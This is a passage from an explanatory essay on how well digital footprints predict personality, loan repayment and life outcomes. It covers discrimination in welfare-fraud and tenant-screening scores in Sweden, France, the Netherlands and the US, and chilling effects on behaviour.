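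Stability is also much easier to achieve than accuracy. A tool that rated everyone's conscientiousness at 50 out of 100 would pass all of these audits, so buyers need evidence that the scores are accurate as well as stable.

### What online traces reveal

Software is better at inferring facts about people, such as age and gender, than at inferring their personalities. For the doctoral thesis *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) collected 17 million Reddit comments by more than 10,000 users. Programs trained on the comments identified users' gender correctly more than 90% of the time, and the programs' age estimates correlated with real ages at up to 0.7. For the Big Five personality traits, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4.

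Facebook Likes can also be used to predict politics, race and sexual orientation. According to a summary by the Data Science Lab, the 2013 model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, Black from white Americans in 95%, and gay from straight men in 88%. These figures refer to pairs, so given one gay man and one straight man, the model rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. Picking out the gay men in a large population is harder, because there are many more straight men to mistake for them.

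Income is about as predictable as personality. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income among 2,623 Americans.

A personality score may partly measure something else, such as age. Gjurković gives the example of young people's slang and short sentences, which a program could mistake for impulsiveness. His system, SIMPA, guards against this by matching what users write to specific statements from personality questionnaires. It can show which sentences led to a rating, and it can leave a trait unrated when there is too little evidence. A company that has promised its customers a score for everyone has less reason to let its system leave traits unrated.

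The evidence is much thinner for honesty, loyalty and moral character in general. The Big Five have no scale for honesty. Some questionnaires do, such as HEXACO, which adds a sixth trait called honesty-humility, but they too rely on people's own answers. The closest tendency measured in the diary study was antagonism, which means being hostile, callous or manipulative. The models' ratings of antagonism correlated with self-reports. But for antagonism and one of the other four tendencies, the ratings and self-reports related differently to other facts about the participants, so they may not have measured the same thing.

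Li and colleagues conclude that language models can assist with psychological assessment under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace established tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high. There is often no established test for moral character.

To validate an honesty score, researchers would need to rate people from their digital footprints, give them many real chances to cheat in different settings, and see whether the low scorers cheated more. Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren such chances a century ago. A loyalty score would be even harder to validate, because most people rarely face a serious temptation to betray a friend or an employer, which leaves few occasions to average over.

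## How well scores predict what a person will do

If Ines Moreau's letting agency can predict whether she will pay the rent, it does not need to know whether she is conscientious. Predictions of events are easier to check than ratings of character, but their accuracy depends heavily on the event and on how far ahead it is.

### Ten facts about a furniture order

Much of the case for scoring people by trivial digital traces rests on a study of an online furniture shop in Germany that shipped goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) examined 270,399 purchases from the shop in 2015 and 2016, about 255,000 of them by customers with a credit bureau score. The shop also recorded ten simple facts about each order, such as the device, email provider, time of day and whether the customer typed in capitals. The study counted an order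 as a default if the customer ignored three reminders and the shop passed the bill to debt collectors.

| Customers with a bureau score | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Email from T-Online, a paid service | 0.51% |
| Email from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |
| Mac computer and T-Online email | 0.36% |
| Android device and Yahoo email | 4.30% |

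Some of these facts are probably proxies for income, since T-Online and Apple both charge more than their rivals. Night-time orders may reflect poor self-control or shift work. About 95% of customers who mistyped their email address still paid.

The usual measure of how well a score ranks people is the AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer. Guessing gives 0.5. The credit bureau score had an AUC of 0.683, the ten facts had 0.696, and a model that combined them with the bureau score reached 0.736. Combining them helped because the two scores correlated at only about 0.1, so each contained information the other lacked. When the researchers fitted the models on half of the orders and tested them on the other half, the AUCs fell by less than 0.01. For customers with no bureau score, the ten facts still gave an AUC of about 0.68 in this stricter test, so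 a footprint can rank people whom credit bureaus cannot score. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) add in the published version that using the digital footprint reduced default rates.

Studies of phone data have found similar results. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) matched call records to repayment at a South American phone company. The fifth of customers rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth rated safest. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring* (Alok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) found that installed apps and call logs could substitute for credit bureau scores at a large Indian online lender. Both studies support the general claim that digital footprints predict repayment, but neither retested the German signals, and a Yahoo address may mean something else in India.

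Better ranking does not guarantee good lending, either. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, reports that default rates on digital loans are as high as 40% and that lenders are responding by adding more kinds of data. It also cites a study of a Rwandan phone company in which airtime top-up records alone performed about as well as much more intrusive data.

### Predicting a life six years ahead

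The Fragile Families Challenge tested much longer forecasts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected by social scientists through interviews, tests and home visits from the child's birth to age nine. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

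The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only slightly beat a model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. An R² of 0.19, the best result for grades, would put about 64% of pairs of children in the right order, by the formula used earlier for personality scores.

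This conflicts with the German result less than it seems, because R² and AUC measure different things. If the scores of payers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 at a default rate of 1% corresponds to an R² below 0.01. The shop could sort customers into groups with different odds of defaulting, even though it could not tell which customers would default. That is enough for a business that spreads its losses over a quarter of a million orders.

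To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected error = variation among people with identical records + squared gap between the prediction and that group's true average

Better algorithms and more training cases can shrink the gap but not the variation. Reducing the variation requires changing the task, for instance by collecting different facts or predicting over a shorter period.

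The interviews showed where some of that variation comes from. Bella had a stable, happy childhood until her father died, and she later dropped out of high school. A model predicted that Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75 because he was attending online school from the basement that term and playing video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. The researchers had collected the data when the children were nine, before Bella's father died and before Charles's term of online school.

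The challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Household income was an exception, with an R² of 0.53. At the median, the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a model with a single variable. These models used a fairly small survey to predict six years ahead, whereas many real systems predict weeks or months ahead and could do better.

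### Life records and language models

Larger datasets have not removed the limit on predictive accuracy. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model built on government registers, covering about six million people, found 64% of those who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out had one. Its F1 score, which combines these two shares into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.59. A language model and another network trained on sequences of life events each reached 0.57. Adding people to the training data beyond about 100,000 made little difference.

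Predictions based on a survey of just 1,382 people were better, with an F1 of 0.76, or 0.63 after the researchers adjusted for births being more common in the survey. Much of the advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child. Digital footprints often don't include such plans, and applicants who know that their score depends on their answer have a reason to lie.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They found that even a model with complete data on everyone's intentions would reach an F1 of only about 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population. The best register model scored well below that, so better data or methods could still improve predictions.

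Language models have made clearer progress at predicting the usual course of a life. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the histories of about 65,000 Germans, written out as text. Given part of someone's history, it correctly predicted both the next recorded event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain was in timing, since the two were close at predicting the kind of event alone (61.6% and 58.2%). *LABOR-LLM* (2024) reports that a language model trained on text résumés beat all earlier models at predicting a worker's next job.

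Unusual lives remain harder to predict. *Flattening Sociological Reasoning in LLMs in Life Outcome Inference* tested three reasoning models on 1,949 young people from the Fragile Families study. The models' predictions of education at age 22 were skewed towards the most common results, and they underestimated how many people would end up in a different position from their parents. A lender or college that relied on such predictions would tend to miss people who were about to do unexpectedly well. Much larger models now exist and may find patterns that these missed, but no model could have had data about the death of Bella's father before it happened.

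### When most flagged people are innocent

Even an accurate score can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and that a score catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudsters and 9,900 of the 99,000 honest claimants. Of the 10,700 people flagged, only about 7.5% committed fraud.

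This invented score is much better than the German shop's. If its results follow bell curves, its AUC is about 0.93. The shop's best model, with an AUC of 0.736, would catch only about 35% of defaulters while wrongly flagging 10% of customers who pay.

If the agency raises the threshold, it flags fewer honest people but misses more fraud. The table shows four thresholds for the same score. Its last column gives the range in which each threshold has the lowest total cost of the four, assuming that each missed fraud costs £500.

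| Fraudsters caught | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty | Cheapest if flagging an honest person costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 31,300 | 3% | Under £3.50 |
| 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% | £3.50 to £18 |
| 500 | 1,670 | 23% | £18 to £99 |
| 200 | 150 | 57% | £99 to £667 |

Above £667, flagging nobody would be cheaper than using any of these thresholds. A text message asking a claimant to confirm an address costs so little that the agency can send it to thousands of honest people. Stopping someone's benefits for a month could make them lose their home. An agency that switches from text messages to stopping payments therefore needs a new threshold, even if the score has not changed.

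### Lavender

The most extreme reported use of a score is to choose whom to kill. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Guardian published accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify these accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched the characteristics of militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man.

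The army disputes this. It told CNN that it did not use AI to identify suspected terrorists, though it did not deny that Lavender existed, as Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI*. It also told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives.

If the officers' figures are right, the 90% is most plausibly the share of people on the list who were militants. A 10% error rate across Gaza's more than two million residents would have put some 200,000 people on the list by mistake, far more than the 37,000 it held. That error rate could be acceptable to a furniture shop, but it is appalling on a list of potential bombing targets, where it means about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that a target was a man would not have caught most of those errors, because the check cannot distinguish a militant from other men, such as his brother.

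### How a good test result can mislead

A score can do well in a test and still fail in use. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) traces such failures to the data and to how designers define the problem.

Past decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. The German shop refused to send an invoice to customers whose predicted default rate was above 10%, so the study could not show whether they would have paid, and its AUCs describe only the customers the shop had accepted. Similarly, if fraud investigators look mainly at claimants in one district, they will find most of their fraud there, and a model trained on the results will direct them to the same district again.

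People also change their behaviour once they know the rule. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data may no longer hold once a policy relies on them. A customer who learns that typing a name in lower case looks risky can start using capitals. Berg and colleagues point out that a signal can remain useful if it is costly to fake, as owning a new iPhone is, but such a signal may favour people with money over people who are careful with it. One of the researchers told the debt-collection company EOS, in its *Credit scoring in online retail*, that a shop should regularly check whether the variables still work. The study covered only short-term credit, so it also provides little evidence about whether someone will repay over several years.

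A proxy can differ from what it stands for. "Default" at the furniture shop meant that a bill had gone to debt collectors, on average three and a half months after the order. The collectors recovered about 40% of these claims in full, and 10% to 15% of the defaults were fraud. The label therefore covered thieves, people who could not pay and people who paid late. When the researchers counted only the debts that remained unpaid after collection, the footprint still predicted them well. Other proxies fail much more badly. An Israeli officer quoted by Common Dreams said that Lavender identified suspects by their phones, and that most of its mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

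### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), the computer scientists Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and the information scientist Solon Barocas argue that such problems are too common to treat as isolated mistakes. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems to study closely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

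1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
2. The same objections undermine those claims in all eight cases, and redesigning the systems does not easily remove them.
3. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, instead of leaving its critics to prove harm.

Several of the objections are described above: proxies that don't measure what they are meant to, training data that doesn't represent the people being scored, outcomes that are hard to predict, and strategic behaviour. Wang and her co-authors add that errors can affect some groups more than others, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings that made automation attractive.

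Another of their objections would apply even to a perfect forecast. If the agency knew that Ines would miss a payment, it would still have to decide what to do about it. Refusing her would prevent the loss, but so might moving the due date to the day after her wages arrive. A model trained on missed payments cannot compare these responses unless somebody has tried them and recorded the results.

Defenders of scoring reply that someone has to make these decisions, and that people often predict worse than formulas do. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found that simple statistical rules nearly always matched or beat clinicians. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. One reason is that experts may judge the same file differently on different days. Lundberg and colleagues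 cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut the number of people in pre-trial detention by 40% without increasing crime.

The reply is strong where someone must predict a well-defined event and can check the result. A bank that gave up its scorecard would rely on its managers' hunches, which would probably be less accurate and harder to audit. The bail estimate is less conclusive because it comes from a simulation and judges may have aims besides preventing the outcome the model predicts.

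Organisations can often avoid predicting what an individual will do. A school could offer tutoring to every pupil who is behind in reading, without forecasting who will drop out. A city with too few subsidised flats could hold a lottery among those who qualify. Given the Fragile Families results, an organisation that does need a prediction could first try a model with a few variables, since a complicated one may add little accuracy and would be much harder for the people it scores to understand. The German shop used a simpler safeguard, letting customers who were refused an invoice buy the furniture by paying in advance.

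## Discrimination in scores built on behaviour

A benefit agency that wrongly flags thousands of honest claimants may also be discriminating if most of them are single mothers or immigrants. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A letting agency discriminates directly if it takes 50 points off every woman's score. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the letting agency instead takes 50 points off every part-time worker's score, most of the people it penalises will be women. EU law allows such a rule only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and American law has a similar doctrine called disparate impact.

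Proxy discrimination is a looser term for using a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as the language setting on an applicant's phone in place of ethnicity. It may count as direct discrimination if the proxy matches the protected group almost exactly, and as indirect discrimination if the match is only approximate.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The absence of a column for race or sex in the data does little to settle whether a score discriminates, though organisations often cite it when accused. In an invented example, a screening company has records on 1,000 former tenants from each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 5% failed to pay, compared with 10% in group B. In the same records, 800 people from group A live in the north of the city and 800 from group B live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to pay, so the address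 itself makes no difference.

The company deletes ethnicity from its data and fits a model to addresses alone. In the north, 60 of 1,000 tenants failed to pay, and in the south 90 of 1,000 did, so the model predicts a risk of 6% for northerners and 9% for southerners. The average predicted risk is then 6.6% for group A and 8.4% for group B. More than a third of the original gap remains, even though address itself has no effect on whether tenants pay. A digital footprint contains thousands of features, and a model using only Facebook Likes could tell which person was which in 95% of pairs of one Black and one white American.

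The recorded failures may also be biased, for instance if landlords take group B to court sooner. Once the company has deleted ethnicity from its data, it can no longer check how its score treats the two groups.

### When fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, rejected that way of measuring bias. Both sides had a reasonable definition of fairness, but a score usually cannot satisfy both definitions.

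Suppose a fraud score is used on two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants each. In the first group, 10% have made a false claim, and in the second, 20% have. For both groups, the score's precision (the share of flagged people who made a false claim) is 50%, and its miss rate (the share of false claimants it fails to flag) is 20%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| False claimants | 100 | 200 |
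| Caught | 80 | 160 |
| Honest people flagged | 80 | 160 |
| All honest people | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

An honest person in the second group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The general formula, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × (1 − m)

Here b is the base rate, p the precision and m the miss rate. If p and m are the same for two groups but b differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the score flags no honest people or catches no fraud. To bring the second group's rate down to 8.9% without missing more fraud, the score would need a precision of 69% for that group, so the probability that a flagged person had committed fraud would differ between the groups.

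Differences in base rates between groups can alone produce a gap in false positive rates, so the gap does not by itself prove that anyone designed a score badly. But an honest claimant has little reason to care about precision, which mainly measures how well the agency uses its investigators' time. The base rates also need checking, since past investigations may have concentrated on one group.

### Sweden's parental benefit

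The Swedish Social Insurance Agency happened to produce the data for such a check. Since 2013 it had used machine learning to decide which benefit applicants to investigate, including parents who claimed for days off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 cases from 2017. The model had selected 5,082, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases give an estimate, independent of the model, of how often each group makes mistakes.

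| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of a wrong flag if the application had no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below to above the median | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

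For people with a foreign background the measures conflict, much as in the invented example. The model flagged honest people in this group far more often than honest people with a Swedish background, yet its flags were also right more often. The result for women has no such excuse, because the model treated them worse than men on every measure in the table, although they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. All these ratios compare small numbers, since the model flagged about one in 200 of the 977,730 applications parents sent in.

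The agency designed its own fairness procedure, in which a group failed the first step only if its share of the selected cases was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports points out that this could let a model select nearly four times as many women as men. The agency also counted an application as fraud if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, without establishing intent. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud, compared with just over 6% under a four-day cutoff.

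The agency's own inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment. According to Amnesty International USA, a former data protection officer at the agency warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people. The agency rejected the 2018 analysis and later argued that being wrongly selected for investigation was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That argument is hard to accept, because an investigation can itself delay money that a family needs for rent.

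Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025, and the welfare agency withdrew the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November because there was no longer anything to examine, so IMY never ruled on whether the model was legal. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act.

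### France's family benefits

The French family benefits fund, Cnaf, which pays 13.8 million households, still uses a score to estimate the chance that a household has received over €600 too much within six months. According to the minutes of its ethics committee, Cnaf targets overpayments rather than underpayments because about 90% of underpayments get corrected over time, compared with 40% of overpayments.

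Single parents rank high on the score used by Cnaf, France's family benefits fund. According to a text from the Assemblée nationale that draws on analyses by journalists and campaigners, they are 16% of recipients but undergo 36% of checks. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) gives figures for the model the fund built in 2018. About 31% of single parents' files contained a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. Single parents accounted for 27% of the long, large overpayments but 49% of the top 1% of scores.

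The gap between 27% and 49% arises because investigators work down a ranked list from the top. Single parents' higher average risk gives them an even larger share of the highest scores, where investigators check almost every file. The committee expected single parents to make up about half of those checked if the fund checked 138,000 households, but 40% to 43% if it checked 690,000. Checking more households would therefore spread the burden more evenly, but it would also subject over half a million more households to checks.

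A new model, a logistic regression like Ines Moreau's tenant score, replaced the old one in January 2026. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) lists the model's variables, which include income, benefits received, whether a partner is out of work, and whether a child over 19 lives at home. Cnaf kept income because many benefits depend on it, but left out nationality, gender, address, log-ins to its website and the results of earlier checks. It has also published the code. The score prompts 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that staff carry out by post or in person.

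These exclusions deal mainly with direct discrimination. Nearly all single parents fall into a broad "other situations" category in the work variable, which adds nothing to their score, but they can still score high through income and benefits. A court must decide whether that amounts to unlawful indirect discrimination. Fifteen organisations brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more joined in January 2026. According to Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation, the coalition wants the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and expected a hearing in spring 2026. The lead claimant, La Quadrature du Net (2026), complained in its filing that Cnaf had still not answered its request for the 2018 model, the version in use when the dispute began.

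### The Dutch scandals

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to estimate which childcare benefit applications contained errors, with criteria that included being a single mother, according to Amnesty International Nederland (2024). The model also factored in whether applicants had Dutch nationality, a practice the Dutch data protection regulator found discriminatory in 2020. Officials treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over small mistakes and demanded that they repay years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

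The model influenced whom officials checked, but a separate rule meant that a parent with one missing receipt could lose the whole benefit. Even with an unbiased model, that rule would still have ruined families, though they would have been a more representative group. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that risk-based checks had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment.

The tax administration also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening, using data from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator found that the list had no legal basis and no properly defined purpose. About 270,000 people were on it, and in 2022 the regulator fined the tax administration €3.7 million.

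The Dutch system SyRI linked government databases to find possible benefit and tax fraud. Its data included debts, water and electricity use, and household composition. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind it for violating the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that nobody could verify whether SyRI avoided bias without its risk model, which the state had refused to disclose. This was a particular concern because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

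The Dutch education agency DUO used a much simpler system to check student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and some falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk profile to choose whom to visit at home. The profile weighed the type of course and the distance from the parents' address, which seems relevant because claiming to live around the corner from one's parents is an easy way to cheat. But students with a migration background more often take vocational courses and live near their families. Amnesty found that the checks discriminated by race and socioeconomic status. The minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

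### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the code, the training data and the model, so they could change one fact about an imaginary person and see how the score changed. The model used 315 facts about each person. These included mental health history, relationships and languages spoken, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Gender and language skill affected the score, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the investigation, and poor Dutch can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The city told the reporters that it had never run the code written to test for such bias.

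Amsterdam tried much harder. It consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, tested its model for bias and gave the reporters everything they asked for. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model, Smart Check, used 15 criteria chosen to avoid sensitive characteristics, and a method that shows how much each criterion contributes. In early tests, it still wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned.

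The correction worked on past cases, but when the city scored real applications in a 2023 pilot, the bias reversed, now working against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that these remaining biases led the city to scrap the system. Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed closer review, so the city had little benefit to justify the unfairness.

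The pilot shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old data and fail the same test on new applicants, but one pilot cannot prove that fair welfare scoring is impossible.

### How much of this was AI

| System | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning model, officials' own choices | Regulator found discrimination |
| Dutch tax fraud list | Register of suspicions | Regulator found it unlawful |
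| SyRI | Not disclosed | Court struck down the law in 2020 |
| Dutch student grants | Fixed rules | Ended in 2023, repayments |
| Rotterdam | Machine learning | Ended in 2021 |
| Amsterdam | Machine learning | Dropped after the 2023 pilot |
| France | Logistic regression | New version in use, old one before the court |
| Sweden | Machine learning | Withdrawn in 2025, no ruling |

DUO discriminated for eleven years using fixed rules that were not learned from data, and the tax fraud list mostly stored suspicions. These cases are therefore poor evidence that machine learning discriminates more than older methods do. Few of them can be compared with what officials would have done unaided, and they are not a representative sample, because journalists and campaigners look for the systems that seem worst. In Rotterdam, machine learning made it possible to combine hundreds of facts in ways that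 nobody at the city had checked. None of the eight systems is known to have used a language model, which would bring biases of its own.

The Dutch cases have still shaped the debate over AI. The European Commission drew on them in its guidelines on the social scoring ban, and Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports Amnesty's demand to go further.

### Tenants and borrowers with thin records

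Private scores can disadvantage people when they are based on too little information. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a poor tenant's rent. The landlord's agent turned her down because of her score from the screening company SafeRent, although she could show a long record of paying rent on time. She and others sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but left out the voucher, and so had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

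When a government voucher pays about three-quarters of the rent, an old credit card debt is a weak predictor of whether the landlord will get paid. In November 2024 a federal court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million with SafeRent, which admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the score. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

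Credit scores have a related weakness. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because their files list few past loans. A careful borrower and a careless one look much alike if each has only one old credit card, so a lender has to treat both as average. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approval rates between disadvantaged and other applicants. Letting the model use race would do little, because it wouldn't supply the missing loan history.

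### The case for behavioural data and for models

Lenders have reason to collect more data about people with thin credit records. The German furniture shop's ten facts worked almost as well for ranking customers without a credit score as for ranking those with one. In 2019 America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published test results from Upstart, a lender that also considers education and employment. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average, and approvals rose by at least 23% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Upstart ran the comparison itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

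A more flexible algorithm may do less for equality than new kinds of data. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared machine learning with older methods on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. The two results are consistent if the underlying problem is missing information. Bank transactions can show whether someone with an empty credit file pays the rent, which a better algorithm can't infer from the file alone. But new data also brings new proxies. A lender that favours applicants from certain colleges may be favouring those whose families could afford the fees.

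Defenders of models also argue that their bias is easier to find and fix than an official's. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made this case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018):

1. People can hide their reasons for a decision or be unaware of them.
2. A model's designers have to specify its target, its inputs and its training data, and can keep a record of all three.
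3. An auditor with access can run the model on thousands of cases, changing one fact at a time.
4. Once someone has found the bias, changing the model changes every later decision, while retraining a thousand officials may change few.

The best example is a score widely used in American hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that it predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the score made Black patients look healthier. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A similar fault in the judgment of hundreds of doctors would have been far harder to find.

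The argument depends on step 3, which requires access that the welfare agencies often withheld. Lighthouse Reports spent three years asking the Swedish agency for information before getting the data from its inspectorate. Britain's benefits department did assess its own model, and in February 2024 it found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Computer Weekly, the public learned of the assessment through a freedom of information request.

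Measuring a bias doesn't always show how to remove it, as Amsterdam found. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Sweden's agency now receives absence data from employers, so it can check directly whether a parent missed work. France has begun to fill in income on claimants' forms automatically, and for these claims the share of single parents in the top 5% of scores is 40%, down from 43%.

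## Chilling effects: how people change when they may be scored

A score can change how people behave before anyone uses it against them. If a renter hears that letting agencies read applicants' posts, she may leave an online tenants' rights group, even if no agency has ever rejected anyone for belonging to one. This is called a chilling effect, when people refrain from lawful acts because they may be watched or judged.

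Two other reactions can look much the same. If Ines starts paying her bills on time, the score has deterred late payment, as intended. If she fills in a form at 1 a.m. but waits until morning to send it, she is gaming the score, because she is no more reliable than before. Any of these changes could raise her score, and the screening company could not easily tell from its records which one had happened.

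A system can chill more than it deters. Suppose a government cancels the visas of foreign students who incite violence online, and a student would pay $20,000 to keep their visa. The government catches half of those who incite violence but also wrongly flags one in 200 of those who lawfully criticise it.

expected cost of an act = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Incitement then costs a student $10,000 on average, and lawful criticism costs $100. A student who values posting a criticism at less than $100 will stay quiet. Cutting the mistakes by 90% would reduce the cost of criticism to $10. Doubling the penalty would raise it to $200, and would deter little more incitement if $10,000 already put most people off. In 1978, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer traced chilling effects to this kind of error and uncertainty.

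The calculation depends on the risk people believe they face, which can be much higher than the real one. Vague rules make this worse because people can't tell which posts are safe. Jonathon Penney, another legal scholar, adds in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation. He argues that people who feel watched also conform to what they think others expect, so they may say approved things as well as hold back disapproved ones.

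### Measuring what people did not do

Researchers have to infer the posts that people decided not to write, because nobody keeps a record of them. Each method of inferring them has a different weakness.

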